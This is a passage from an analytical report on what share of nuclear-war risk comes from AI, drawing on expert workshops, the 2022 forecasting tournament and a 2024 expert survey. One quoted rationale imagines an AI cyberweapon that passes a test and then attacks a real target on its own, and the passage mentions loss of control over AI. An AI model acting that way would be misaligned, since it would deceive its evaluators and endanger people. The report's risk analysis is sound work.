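| Human-Controlled Stability | Limited to support tasks | Strong, but hard to verify |
| Asymmetric Instability | Cautious in the US and China, aggressive in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea | Broken down |

The organisers asked participants not to "fight the scenario". They asked which decisions before 2030 would produce each world, what its greatest risks and opportunities were, and which safeguards would help. They did not ask how likely any of the worlds was. Three of the four descriptions include near misses caused by AI errors, so a participant who came away thinking that such incidents are likely may have taken that idea from the exercise's assumptions.

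The Institute for Security and Technology has published the questions but not the answers, so it is unclear whether the groups disagreed. Its chief executive, Philip Reiner, gave his own conclusions in *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025). He said that the people who operate NC3 are reluctant to add powerful AI because they distrust it and the data behind it, but that AI is "poised to seep into" many of the subsystems over time. If he is right, governments may never make a single, visible decision to adopt it.

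From 14 to 16 July 2025, about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago. The panels were off the record, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), so the main public result is a declaration. The University of Chicago counts 13 laureates and 40 experts among those who issued it. The Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) refers to "unprecedented and serious risks" from AI and other emerging technologies, and calls for stronger human control over nuclear command and more time for decisions. It also asks every nuclear power to require at least two people for any decision to use nuclear weapons, because humans are fallible too. The declaration includes only what all its signatories could accept, and it does not show how they ranked AI against the other dangers listed, such as missile defence and the end of arms control treaties.

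The Federation of American Scientists published the overall results of its work with the Future of Life Institute in May 2026. More than 300 people attended the workshops, but not all of them discussed nuclear war, because the workshops also covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the wider military use of AI. The federation describes risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence, and argues that AI may increase all three. It uses this formula to organise the problem and does not try to predict a single future.

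It records a disagreement about AI itself. One camp thinks much of the current excitement is unfounded. Another expects a powerful but normal technology, comparable to electricity, whose main dangers come from hasty use and excessive trust. A third thinks AI could become an autonomous power beyond human control. The federation relies mostly on the second and third views, so it takes seriously the danger of losing control of AI, which both 2018 papers mostly left out. RAND set superintelligence aside, and the Livermore summary treated the question of whether machines would obey people as outside its scope.

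### Will leaders hand over the decision to launch?

Several of these discussions include a sceptical argument about AI control of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* puts it most plainly, predicting that no government will delegate nuclear launch to machines, now or in the future. The Livermore participants also thought leaders would not knowingly choose to do so, because democratic and autocratic leaders alike want to keep this power for themselves.

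According to Geist and Lohn, Soviet leaders late in the Cold War reportedly considered a version of their Perimeter system that would fire the surviving missiles automatically if it could not reach the political leadership. They had a strong motive to automate, because they feared an American attack that would kill them before they could respond. Even so, they seem to have chosen a version that passed authority to human commanders. Geist and Lohn add that automatic retaliation is of little use for harder problems of nuclear strategy, such as forcing a rival to back down or stopping a crisis from escalating.

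Still, the incentives could change. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2025 that some analysts were pushing for more automation, and even for delegating nuclear decisions. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If so, a leader might try to frighten an opponent by automating part of the response, or by pretending to.

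The main reply to the sceptics is that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if no decisions are delegated to it. Geist said in the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018), "New AI capabilities might make people think they're going to lose if they hesitate." Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could trigger a war by reinforcing human blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information during a crisis.

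The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The AI Frontiers author also thinks that AI is making a nuclear war started by humans more likely, through arms races, miscalculation and speed. They differ mainly over which danger deserves attention. AI's share of the risk includes wars in which humans order the launch, so someone can be certain that no government will delegate a launch decision to AI and still attribute half of the risk to AI.

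A small share requires a different argument, closer to that of RAND's Complacents, that AI will barely change what leaders know, believe or fear. The workshops provide little evidence against this view, because their participants were exchanging predictions. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, likewise points out that claims about AI's destabilising effects had rested on literature reviews, scenarios and war games meant to illustrate ideas. The belief that AI will change little is equally untested.

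### Why the workshops give reasons but no magnitudes

A statement such as "AI could undermine deterrence by 2040" does not specify the size of the effect. One participant might think AI raises the yearly risk of nuclear war from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent, and another might think it raises the risk to 2 per cent. Both could sign the statement, although AI accounts for about 1 per cent of the resulting risk in the first view and 50 per cent in the second. Discussion is good for listing the channels through which AI could affect the risk, finding weak steps in arguments and revealing where professions disagree, as it did in San Francisco. Participants who agree on the channels may still disagree widely about the total effect.

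The workshop summaries are probably also more alarming than the opinion of all relevant experts would be, because of who attends. People who give up a day to discuss AI and nuclear war probably think the subject is important. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that their AI participants were probably more interested in safety than most people in the field, so their workshops may have underrepresented the Complacents. The Chicago assembly met expressly to prevent nuclear war, so it probably attracted few people who thought the danger was small.

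Secrecy could bias the workshops' conclusions in either direction. The Institute for Security and Technology used fictional worlds partly to avoid classified subjects, and the Federation of American Scientists kept its 2025 workshop unclassified. Officials who know how NC3 uses AI could not share that knowledge, whether it was reassuring or frightening.

The meetings are also not independent of one another. Andrew Reddie, who co-wrote the Livermore summary with two others, was senior adviser on the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report. In 2023 he and Reiner co-wrote, with others, a paper on AI and NC3 that is cited in the federation's background reading for its 2025 workshop. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but when several workshops name the same dangers, part of their agreement may come from the same people and papers. It should therefore count for less than the same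 conclusion from unconnected groups.

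## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate the probabilities of dangers from nuclear weapons, AI and other sources. None of the nuclear questions mentioned AI, so the tournament did not directly measure how much of the risk of nuclear war comes from AI. That has to be inferred from how the nuclear forecasts change over time, how they compare with the AI forecasts, and the reasons participants wrote down.

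### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute's summary of the nuclear results lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts as participants, but the summary of the AI results that Hadshar wrote with the institute reverses these numbers. The first count must be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the main nuclear question.

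Participants forecast in four stages: first alone, then after discussion in a team drawn only from their own group, then after discussion in a mixed team of experts and superforecasters, and finally after reading another team's arguments. Each team wrote a "rationale" summarising its members' arguments, but everyone kept an individual forecast. The published medians come from the last stage. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group moved the other's views much, although the organisers paid people to be persuasive. The final medians therefore probably differ little from what participants believed at the start.

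Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the forecaster for accuracy, a problem that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call slow feedback in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. For deadlines after 2030, the organisers instead used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. This rewards knowing the prevailing opinion, so participants who had thought hard about AI and nuclear war, but doubted that others had, could not raise their scores by putting that thinking into their forecasts. However, the organisers also awarded prizes for good rationales, which gave participants some reason to write such arguments down.

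### What the nuclear questions asked

For the main question, participants estimated the probability that "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons" would, within five years, kill more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of that period. In 2022 that meant about 800 million people. A second question was whether such incidents would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Both had deadlines at the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. A third was whether the use of a nuclear weapon "in a single event" would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024 or 2030.

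The organisers avoided the phrase "nuclear war" so that nobody had to decide which conflicts are wars. A nuclear attack by terrorists would count, as would a launch in response to a false alarm. Participants were not asked to consider accidental detonations, weapons tests, dirty bombs or accidents at power plants. The questions therefore cover deliberate and inadvertent use but only part of accidental use.

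These are the groups' median forecasts for the two larger thresholds:

| Group | Respondents | Over 10% of humanity, by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 | Extinction, by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear experts | 13 | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Specialists in existential risk generally | 15 | 1% | 3.08% | 7.24% | 0.03% | 0.17% | 0.7% |
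| Other experts | 45 | 1.4% | 4% | 8% | 0.01% | 0.071% | 0.19% |
| Public (college graduates) | 478 | 4% | 6% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

One fewer person answered the extinction question in each of the third and fourth groups. The college graduates answered a separate survey and took no part in the discussions.

Thirty-seven superforecasters gave a median probability of 1.5 per cent that a nuclear event would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024, and 4 per cent by 2030. Four nuclear experts gave 2 and 4.5 per cent.

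The nuclear experts' figures come from very few people. With 13 answers, the median is the seventh-highest. The 13 were not a random sample of their profession, but even if they had been, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the median would run from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest. About 42 per cent of all the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives extreme risks a high priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Only one nuclear expert forecast the number of warheads in the world.

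Nuclear experts put the risk at the 10 per cent threshold twice as high as superforecasters did, and the risk of extinction about seven times as high. The institute suggests that the groups may disagree less about the chance of nuclear conflict than about nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that could follow if soot from burning cities blocked the sun. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could starve much of the world, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would cause a severe winter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so there is little reason to prefer either group on its record.

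The choice of threshold also affects what the forecasts can show about AI. A nuclear catastrophe that killed 10 per cent of humanity would almost certainly include an explosion that killed more than 1,000 people, so a superforecaster who held both medians for 2030 would expect about one such explosion in eight to be part of a catastrophe on that scale. If AI raised the probability of small and large nuclear wars by the same factor, it would account for the same share of the risk at both thresholds. But AI might mostly cause limited exchanges, such as a mistaken launch that leaders then contain. It would then account for a larger share of the smaller events, and forecasts on the 10 per cent question would barely reflect this effect. Forecasts on the 1,000-death question would reflect it, but only up to 2030, the question's last deadline.

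### How the rules treat a nuclear war that AI causes

The tournament used a but-for test to decide whether nuclear weapons caused a catastrophe, and the organisers suggested applying it by imagining that the weapons had unexpectedly failed. Suppose warning software wrongly reports an attack, a government launches its missiles, and the war and the nuclear winter after it kill a billion people. If the weapons had failed, those people would probably have lived, so the war counts as a nuclear catastrophe. This is true however the war began, even if AI started it. But if an AI system killed most of humanity with an engineered pathogen and also set off a few warheads, the weapons would not count as the cause, because the deaths would have happened anyway.

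Under the same test for AI, the false-alarm war would also count as an AI catastrophe, because the missiles would not have been launched if the software had worked. Participants seem to have reasoned this way when they named nuclear weapons as a possible means of an AI catastrophe.

The nuclear figure should therefore include every nuclear war above the threshold, whether or not AI contributed to it. It is the risk with AI in the formula for the net AI-attributable share. The tournament has no figure for the risk without AI, so nobody can calculate the net share from it. The AI figure is not a substitute, because it also includes catastrophes that do not involve nuclear weapons.

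It can still set a ceiling. Someone who counts every AI-caused nuclear war as an AI catastrophe cannot think such wars are more likely than AI catastrophes of all kinds. Dividing that person's AI forecast by their nuclear forecast gives the largest gross caused share they could consistently believe in, and the net share cannot be larger than the gross one. For the superforecasters, at the 10 per cent threshold, the medians give:

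| Superforecasters' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Ceiling on AI's share of nuclear risk | 2% | 40% | 53% |

The ceiling for 2030 is very low because superforecasters in 2022 thought an AI catastrophe so unlikely within eight years that AI could have accounted for almost none of the nuclear risk they saw in that period. The later ceilings are much looser, and the true shares were probably well below them, because the teams also listed pathogens, nanobots, attacks on supply chains and technologies not yet invented as ways for AI to kill on this scale. These ratios use medians, so they only approximate what a typical superforecaster could believe. The ceilings do not apply to any superforecasters who took "AI catastrophe" to mean only a machine turning on humanity and left out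 human mistakes made with AI.

The published medians don't give a similar ceiling for the nuclear experts, because they come from different groups. The median of 12 per cent for AI catastrophe by 2100 comes from 30 AI experts, and the median of 8 per cent for nuclear catastrophe comes from 13 nuclear experts. Dividing the first by the second would give a share of 150 per cent, which is impossible.

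### Why the medians do not add up

The organisers also asked for the probability that more than 10 per cent of humanity would die within five years from any cause. The superforecasters' medians were 0.85 per cent by 2030, 3.85 per cent by 2050 and 9.05 per cent by 2100. Their medians for separate causes do not add up to the 2100 total, so the medians for nuclear weapons and AI, which equal 44 and 24 per cent of it, cannot be read as exact shares of the risk. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave medians of 0.8 per cent for engineered pathogens and 1 per cent for natural ones by 2100. Together with the medians for nuclear weapons, AI and natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, these add up to about 8 per cent, one point less than the total. The gap is proportionally larger for extinction, where the parts add up to 0.47 per cent and the total is 1 per cent.

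Overlap cannot explain why the total exceeds the sum of the parts. If participants counted some nuclear wars under both headings, the parts should add up to more than the total. Part of the gap probably comes from dangers that had no question of their own. Another part arises because the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians. Suppose three forecasters estimate the risks from nuclear weapons, AI and pathogens, and each gives a different danger 6 per cent and the other two 1 per cent each. The median for every danger is 1 per cent, so the medians add up to 3 per cent, but each forecaster puts the total at about 8 per cent.

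The three also agree about the total but disagree entirely about where it comes from, so a ratio of medians can hide the disagreement that matters for AI's share. A better method is to calculate that share for each respondent and then take the median.

The forecasts fit how superforecasters would spend money, at least for large sums. When the organisers asked them after the tournament how they would divide $50 billion among the risks in a world that had spent nothing on them, they gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. But they gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers, possibly because they thought it had received too little so far.

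### The risk per year

If participants expected AI to make nuclear catastrophe more likely as it improved, their forecasts should rise faster than the time available. A hazard rate, the probability per year that an event happens given that it has not happened yet, makes this visible. For a period that starts with a cumulative probability of P₁ and ends with P₂:

hazard rate = [ln(1 − P₁) − ln(1 − P₂)] ÷ years in the period

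When the probabilities are small, this is nearly the same as subtracting them and dividing by the years. The superforecasters gave 0.5 per cent by 2030 and 1.83 per cent by 2050, so the risk between those dates is about 1.33 per cent over 20 years, or 0.067 per cent a year. Counting from the end of October 2022, the medians at the 10 per cent threshold imply these rates:

| Yearly risk | To end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
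|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, superforecasters | 0.061% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
| Nuclear, nuclear experts | 0.123% | 0.123% | 0.098% |
| Nuclear, public | 0.500% | 0.105% | 0.087% |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI, AI experts | 0.043% | 0.239% | 0.153% |

The superforecasters' and nuclear experts' median forecasts imply a yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe that is almost flat until 2050 and somewhat lower afterwards. Averaged from 2022 to each of the three deadlines, the risk is 0.05 to 0.07 per cent for superforecasters and 0.11 to 0.12 per cent for nuclear experts. No effect of AI is visible in these medians.

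A large effect would have shown up in the superforecasters' medians. If they had expected AI to double the yearly risk from 2041 onwards and nothing else to change, the medians would have been about 2.3 per cent by 2050 and 8.1 per cent by 2100, not 1.83 and 4. Smaller effects could easily be missed, because details of the questions shift the rates by a similar amount. The forecasts of the 37 superforecasters who answered the 1,000-death question imply a yearly risk of 0.7 per cent to the end of 2024 and 0.43 per cent from 2025 to 2030. The earlier rate is presumably higher because of the war in Ukraine. If catastrophe risk followed the same pattern, it would have dropped to about 0.053 per cent a year by the late 2020s, and the 0.067 per cent after 2030 would be an increase of about a quarter. But the rules only count deaths before the deadline. If a forecaster assumed that famine would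 take two years to kill most of its victims, only wars in the first six years or so would count towards the 2030 figure. The yearly risk in that period would then be 0.08 per cent, and the 0.067 per cent after 2030 would be a decrease.

A flat rate could still include risk from AI. Participants could have expected AI's contribution to rise while other causes of nuclear war declined, or thought that AI was already adding a constant amount of risk in 2022. The rates are also calculated from medians, and the median participant for 2030 may not be the same person as for 2100.

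### What could explain the flat rate

Participants may have counted the nuclear wars they expected AI to cause in their AI forecasts and left them out of their nuclear forecasts. That would break the tournament's rules, but participants may not have read them closely, and most of the published remarks linking AI to nuclear war come from the rationales on the AI questions. One forecaster argued that armed forces tend to adopt technology they do not understand, and that "the possibility of AI leading to nuclear war is increasing over time". One team reasoned that militaries want to respond faster to a suspected attack and would therefore involve AI in the decision, mistakenly believing it was less likely to launch by accident. A third rationale described an American-style cyberweapon, built to take over industrial control systems and start nuclear wars, that passes a test and then decides to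 prove itself on a real target.

This effect would be largest if every AI catastrophe were a nuclear war and superforecasters had left all of them out of the nuclear figure. Adding the two rates would then give a yearly nuclear risk of about 0.063 per cent to 2030, 0.103 per cent from 2031 to 2050 and 0.073 per cent after that, with AI responsible for about 35 per cent of the risk over the whole period. The real effect must be much smaller, since the teams listed many other ways for AI to cause a catastrophe.

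Another explanation is that participants did think about AI and concluded that its harms and benefits roughly cancel. One team wrote that AI might make nuclear first strikes more possible, but "it might also make them less possible", or might have little effect on deterrence. Other participants expected little effect because they thought no government would let AI control nuclear weapons. One argued that a nuclear exchange has built-in delays, so faster decisions would bring no benefit and only add the risk of misreading a sensor. This argument applies to the decision to launch, but not to other ways AI could affect the risk, such as forged messages or submarine tracking. It would be a coincidence if harms and benefits balanced exactly in all three periods, but a belief that AI hardly matters would produce the same flat rate without a coincidence.

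The participants' methods offer a simpler explanation. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. For nuclear catastrophe, the most common base rate was zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than 10 per cent of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Some used the "rule of three", by which if something has not happened in *n* years, one can be 95 per cent confident that its yearly probability is below 3 ÷ *n*. Here that limit is 3 ÷ 77, or 3.9 per cent a year. This is more than 60 times the rate the superforecasters settled on, so anyone who used the rule had to make a large adjustment by judgment. Others counted the near misses of the Cold War and guessed how likely each had been to end in war. All these methods give every future year the same probability unless the forecaster changes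 it deliberately. One team reported a split between forecasters who spread the probability evenly over time and those who thought the period up to the end of 2024 was unusually dangerous.

The organisers' question sheet may also have led participants to forecast a flat rate. It listed earlier estimates, including a 2008 survey in which experts gave a 10 per cent chance that nuclear wars would kill a billion people by 2100. Spread evenly from 2008 to 2100, that chance is 0.11 per cent a year, close to the rate that nuclear experts forecast in 2022. The similarity could be a coincidence, but a participant who divided such a figure by the number of years would have produced a flat rate without considering AI.

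Participants could forecast a rising yearly risk when they saw a reason for one. The superforecasters' yearly risk of AI catastrophe is about 30 times higher in 2031–2050 than before 2031. Their yearly risk of human extinction from nuclear weapons is about ten times higher after 2050 than before 2031, although numbers as small as 0.001 and 0.01 per cent may be little more than convenient powers of ten. Their yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe did not rise, however, even though their medians have the number of nuclear-armed states growing from nine in 2024 to 11 in 2050 and the number of warheads from 12,700 to 13,500 by 2040. Since these expected changes did not raise the forecast, the absence of an AI effect is only weak evidence that participants considered AI and judged it unimportant.

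The rationales suggest that most participants did not think for long about how AI would affect nuclear risk. Forecasting Research Institute staff reviewed the teams' arguments about nuclear catastrophe and extinction, and found that the most important disagreements were over base rates, near misses and nuclear winter. AI appears only in a list of further uncertainties, as the question "How would transformative AI affect nuclear risk?", alongside questions about whether militaries would target cities and how well people could adapt to a nuclear winter. The institute warns that some participants wrote far more than others, so the rationales may not represent everyone's views. Still, if many participants had expected AI to change the risk substantially over 78 years, at least one team would probably have argued about it at length.

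The most likely reasons for the flat rate are therefore that participants habitually used base rates and paid little attention to AI. A question about the risk of nuclear catastrophe if advanced AI arrived by some date would have forced them to consider how AI affects that risk, but the conditional questions in the survey after the tournament were about human extinction.

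## The 2024 survey of nuclear experts and superforecasters

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, an organisation that works on nuclear risk, surveyed a much larger group of nuclear specialists. For one question, participants estimated how much the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, defined as an event that kills more than 10 million people, would fall if five nuclear powers restricted their use of AI in NC3. They did not directly estimate the share of the risk that comes from AI, but their answers imply a minimum for it.

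### How the researchers ran the survey

Williams and colleagues first interviewed 14 people with long experience of nuclear policy to learn which future events would change their view of the risk. They used the answers to write two surveys. In the first, which ran from March to May 2024, participants estimated the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 and how that estimate would change if certain events happened by 2030. In the second, which ran from June to August, participants judged policies meant to reduce the risk.

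To qualify as experts, participants needed at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The researchers emailed 514 specialists and also advertised through professional networks. Of the 110 qualified experts who finished the first survey, 109 finished the second, as did 39 of the 41 superforecasters. The median time spent on the two surveys was nine hours overall, about 7.5 for experts and 13 for superforecasters. Participants also gave written reasons for their forecasts.

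Only about a dozen nuclear experts answered the main nuclear question in the 2022 tournament, so the 2024 survey's expert medians are much better evidence of what specialists think. However, only five of the 2024 experts were born in Russia and one in China, compared with a quarter in the United States and 15 per cent in Pakistan. Most worked at universities or think tanks, and only a minority had government experience, so few are likely to know how any state uses AI in its NC3.

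### The probability of a catastrophe by 2045

Participants estimated the probability that, by 2045, incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The last column of the table below spreads each median evenly over the years from spring 2024 to the start of 2045.

| Group | Respondents | Median | Interquartile range | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
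| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1–35% | 0.5% |

The experts disagreed widely. People with low forecasts pointed out that no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 and that 10 million deaths would probably require attacks on several large cities. People with high forecasts stressed the wars and rivalries between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the collapse of arms control treaties.

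The superforecasters' median is oddly low compared with the one from 2022. The earlier group's forecasts implied a yearly risk of 0.06 to 0.07 per cent for a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity, about 80 times the 2024 survey's threshold of 10 million deaths. A catastrophe that large would also count in the 2024 survey, so no single person could consistently hold both views. The two groups had different members and answered in different years, but the gap shows how much a median can shift for reasons unrelated to AI. Asking each person how AI would change their own forecast is therefore a better way to look for its effect than comparing total risk across surveys.

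The study also exists as an article. Its abstract, in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, gives the same two medians and does not mention AI. Harvard Kennedy School's notice of the seminar (2025) dates the presentation to 21 October 2025.

The researchers' summary of the reasons for the main forecast also leaves out AI, though it refers to emerging technologies, disinformation and cyber threats. Participants did mention AI when explaining their estimates of the chance of an inadvertent detonation. One wrote that "some form of AI" might soon raise the risk through bugs or cyberattacks with unintended consequences. Participants who put the chance of an inadvertent detonation by 2030 above 20 per cent included AI in NC3 among their reasons. As in 2022, participants rarely brought up AI when considering nuclear war as a whole.

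### Events that AI could help to bring about

Four questions in the first survey come close to the channels through which AI could matter, although none isolates AI from other technology.

One question asked participants to imagine that, in 2030, most of an expert panel judged American, Russian or Chinese missile submarines significantly less reliable for a second strike than in 2024 because of better detection. The median participant would not change the forecast of catastrophe (a relative risk of 1), and those who would change it disagreed about the direction. This contrasts with the RAND workshops, where Geist and Lohn concluded that AI could strain stability mainly by making states fear the loss of their retaliatory forces, although their detailed case concerned launchers on land. Participants may have thought that a state could adapt before 2045, or that doubts about one country's submarines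 would still leave the other two fleets secure. They may also have doubted that a panel's opinion would reflect what governments believe. The result therefore gives no support to the view that tracking drives much of the risk, but it does not show that tracking is harmless.

For the entanglement question, participants supposed that conventional and nuclear weapons, and the systems that command them, had become significantly more intertwined. Acton worried that in this situation a conventional attack could look like an attempt to disarm the country attacked. Participants' forecasts rose, but by less than when they supposed a war between nuclear powers or a new nuclear state.

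A third question supposed that nuclear weapons and their command systems had become significantly more vulnerable to non-nuclear threats. The panel judging this would consider cyberattacks and data analysis that helps to find launchers, but also more accurate conventional missiles, so the answer could be yes for reasons that have little to do with AI. The fourth supposed that all eight states that acknowledge having nuclear weapons had promised to keep humans in control of launches. Four have now done so, but Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not. Williams and colleagues count neither event among those that moved forecasts most. Apart from nuclear detonations themselves, the events that did so were wars involving nuclear powers and the spread of nuclear weapons to new owners.

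### The policy on AI in NC3

The second survey included the direct question about AI. Participants considered a policy under which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would write a joint framework for assessing the risks of AI in NC3. The framework would cover how transparent the AI is, how often it makes mistakes, how well its aims match its users', how easily someone could hack it, how important its task is and how independently it acts. The five states would then declare a moratorium on the uses they judged high-risk, while keeping the rest, and start talks on AI-enabled cyberattacks against NC3.

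Participants judged this policy alongside five others. One would create a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear states, for use in crises. Another would have every nuclear state conduct a "failsafe review", a search for ways its own weapons could be launched by mistake. These are the medians for all six:

| Policy | Relative risk, experts | Relative risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
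|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 0.75 | 0.85 | 15% | 10% |
| Limits on high-risk AI in NC3 | 0.8 | 0.93 | 20% | 9% |
| Failsafe reviews | 0.8 | 0.9 | 15% | 7% |
| Nuclear test ban ratified | 0.9 | 0.95 | 6.5% | 5% |
| US president loses sole authority to launch | 0.9 | 0.97 | 10% | 4% |
| Ban on making new weapons material | 0.91 | 0.97 | 5% | 5% |

By the experts' estimates, the AI policy tied with failsafe reviews as the second most effective, and they thought it the most likely of the six to be adopted. The interquartile range for its relative risk was 0.6 to 0.96 among experts and 0.83 to 0.98 among superforecasters. About a fifth of the experts and a seventh of the superforecasters expected the policy to have no effect.

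Participants also ranked nine policies, the six above and three about particular rivalries. Experts gave the AI policy an average rank of 4.6 when asked which policies they wanted governments to adopt, and 3.6 when asked which a nonprofit should spend $500 million trying to get adopted. They thought that spending would raise the AI policy's chance of adoption from 20 to 30 per cent.

When participants estimated the policy's effect, they assumed that the five states would complete it before 1 January 2027. The deadline in the adoption forecasts was three years later.

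### A minimum for AI's share

Take an expert who holds both median views, and imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. At a 5 per cent risk, 50 of them contain a nuclear catastrophe. With the AI policy in place the number falls to 40. If the policy works only by removing dangerous uses of AI, then at least ten of the 50 catastrophes would not have happened without those uses. AI's gross caused share is therefore at least 10 ÷ 50, or 20 per cent. In general:

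gross caused share ≥ 1 − relative risk of the policy

The minimum is 7 per cent for the median superforecaster. A quarter of the experts gave a relative risk of 0.6 or less, which implies a minimum of at least 40 per cent, and another quarter gave 0.96 or more, which implies a minimum of 4 per cent or less.

This is a minimum for the gross share only, since the net share could be zero if AI prevents as many catastrophes as it causes.

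The true gross share could also be well above the floor, because the policy covers only the NC3 of five states. It does not cover submarine tracking, forged messages, AI in conventional war, fear of a rival's lead, or anything India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel do. A participant who thought AI very dangerous but expected governments to cheat would also have given a relative risk near 1, so an answer of "no effect" is not evidence that AI adds no risk.

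### Does the floor hold?

The inference fails if the policy reduces risk in ways unrelated to AI. Five rival powers that spent two years writing a joint framework might come to trust each other more, or discover faults in ordinary software. The other policies give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Experts expected a ban on making new weapons material to cut the risk by 9 per cent, even though it would leave every existing warhead in place, and a test ban to cut it by 10 per cent. If those reductions came entirely from the general benefits of a big agreement, and the AI policy brought the same benefits, 10 or 11 of its 20 points would be attributable to AI. For superforecasters, the same subtraction leaves 2 to 4 of the 7 points.

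Participants were told to count only the policy's own effects, so these answers are better evidence about causes than the forecasts for submarines or Taiwan. Participants may still have treated the agreement as a sign of good relations, however. Anyone who pictured a calmer world when imagining Russia and the United States signing such a deal would have lowered their forecast too much, making the floor too high.

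A smaller correction works in the opposite direction. The experts' baseline already includes a 20 per cent chance that governments adopt the policy, so the risk without it must be about 1.05 times the baseline. Compared with that higher risk, the policy cuts the risk by about 24 per cent instead of 20. For superforecasters, the reduction is about 8 per cent instead of 7.

The researchers' data cleaning also affects the result. They treated a forecast that the AI moratorium would raise the risk as an error, and corrected or deleted it, unless the participant's written reasons showed that it was intended. The published figures contain no such forecasts, although someone could reasonably think a moratorium harmful, for instance because it might remove software that catches false alarms. The researchers applied the same rule to four of the other policies, and the published figures contain no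 forecasts of increased risk for those either. They did not apply it to the policy on the president's sole authority, for which 8 per cent of experts and 11 per cent of superforecasters forecast an increase.

The rule cannot explain the whole effect. Of the 109 experts who took the second survey, 94 appear in the AI figure. Even if the other 15 had all thought the policy would raise the risk, the median relative risk would lie between 0.8 and 0.96, a reduction of at least 4 per cent.

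The experts' estimate of how much a moratorium on risky AI in NC3 would reduce the risk does not fit well with their other answers. Such a moratorium should work mostly by preventing inadvertent launches. The median expert saw a 1.3 per cent chance of an inadvertent detonation before 2030, and would triple the forecast of catastrophe, to about 15 per cent, if one happened. At the same yearly rate, the chance of an inadvertent detonation by 2045 is about 4.5 per cent, and multiplying this by 15 per cent gives about 0.7 per cent, or 14 per cent of the total risk of 5 per cent. Inadvertent launches of every kind would then account for less of the risk than the AI policy alone would remove. The mismatch is worse for superforecasters, whose answers imply that inadvertent launches account for about 1 per cent of the risk and that the policy would remove 7 per cent.

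This calculation multiplies medians from different questions, and a minority of very high answers could change the result. The policy might also prevent some deliberate use, such as a strike that leaders order on an AI system's advice during a real war. But failsafe reviews show the same mismatch. Experts expected them to cut the risk by a fifth, although sceptical participants objected that reviews mainly address accidents, which contribute little to the danger.

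Asked which rivalry would be the primary cause of a catastrophe, experts gave median probabilities of 20 to 25 per cent for Russia and NATO and 10 to 15 per cent for China and the United States. If the moratorium prevented only wars between these adversaries, it would have to prevent at least half of them to cut the total risk by a fifth. If it also helped in Korea, to which experts gave 20 to 28 per cent, it would have to prevent roughly a third. Few of the arguments for worrying about AI in NC3 imply an effect that large.

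Participants probably overestimated the benefits of all the policies, and the survey's wording may have encouraged them to do so for AI. The background text described today's AI as "error-prone" and its decision-making as "largely inscrutable". The survey included no policy that would add AI to NC3 where it might prevent mistakes, so participants who saw such benefits could not record them. Experts with more years in the field expected less from policies in general.

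Floors of about 10 per cent for the median expert and 2 to 4 per cent for the median superforecaster are therefore easier to defend than floors of 20 and 7 per cent. These floors apply to what typical participants seem to believe about AI's gross share. The actual share could be lower, since the participants could be wrong.

### AI beside the other drivers

Some events would change the forecasts far more than the AI policy would. A war between Russia and the United States with more than 500 deaths in a year would roughly triple the median forecast of catastrophe in both groups, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. If the policy's relative risk is 0.8, the uses of AI it would stop raise the risk by a factor of only 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8).

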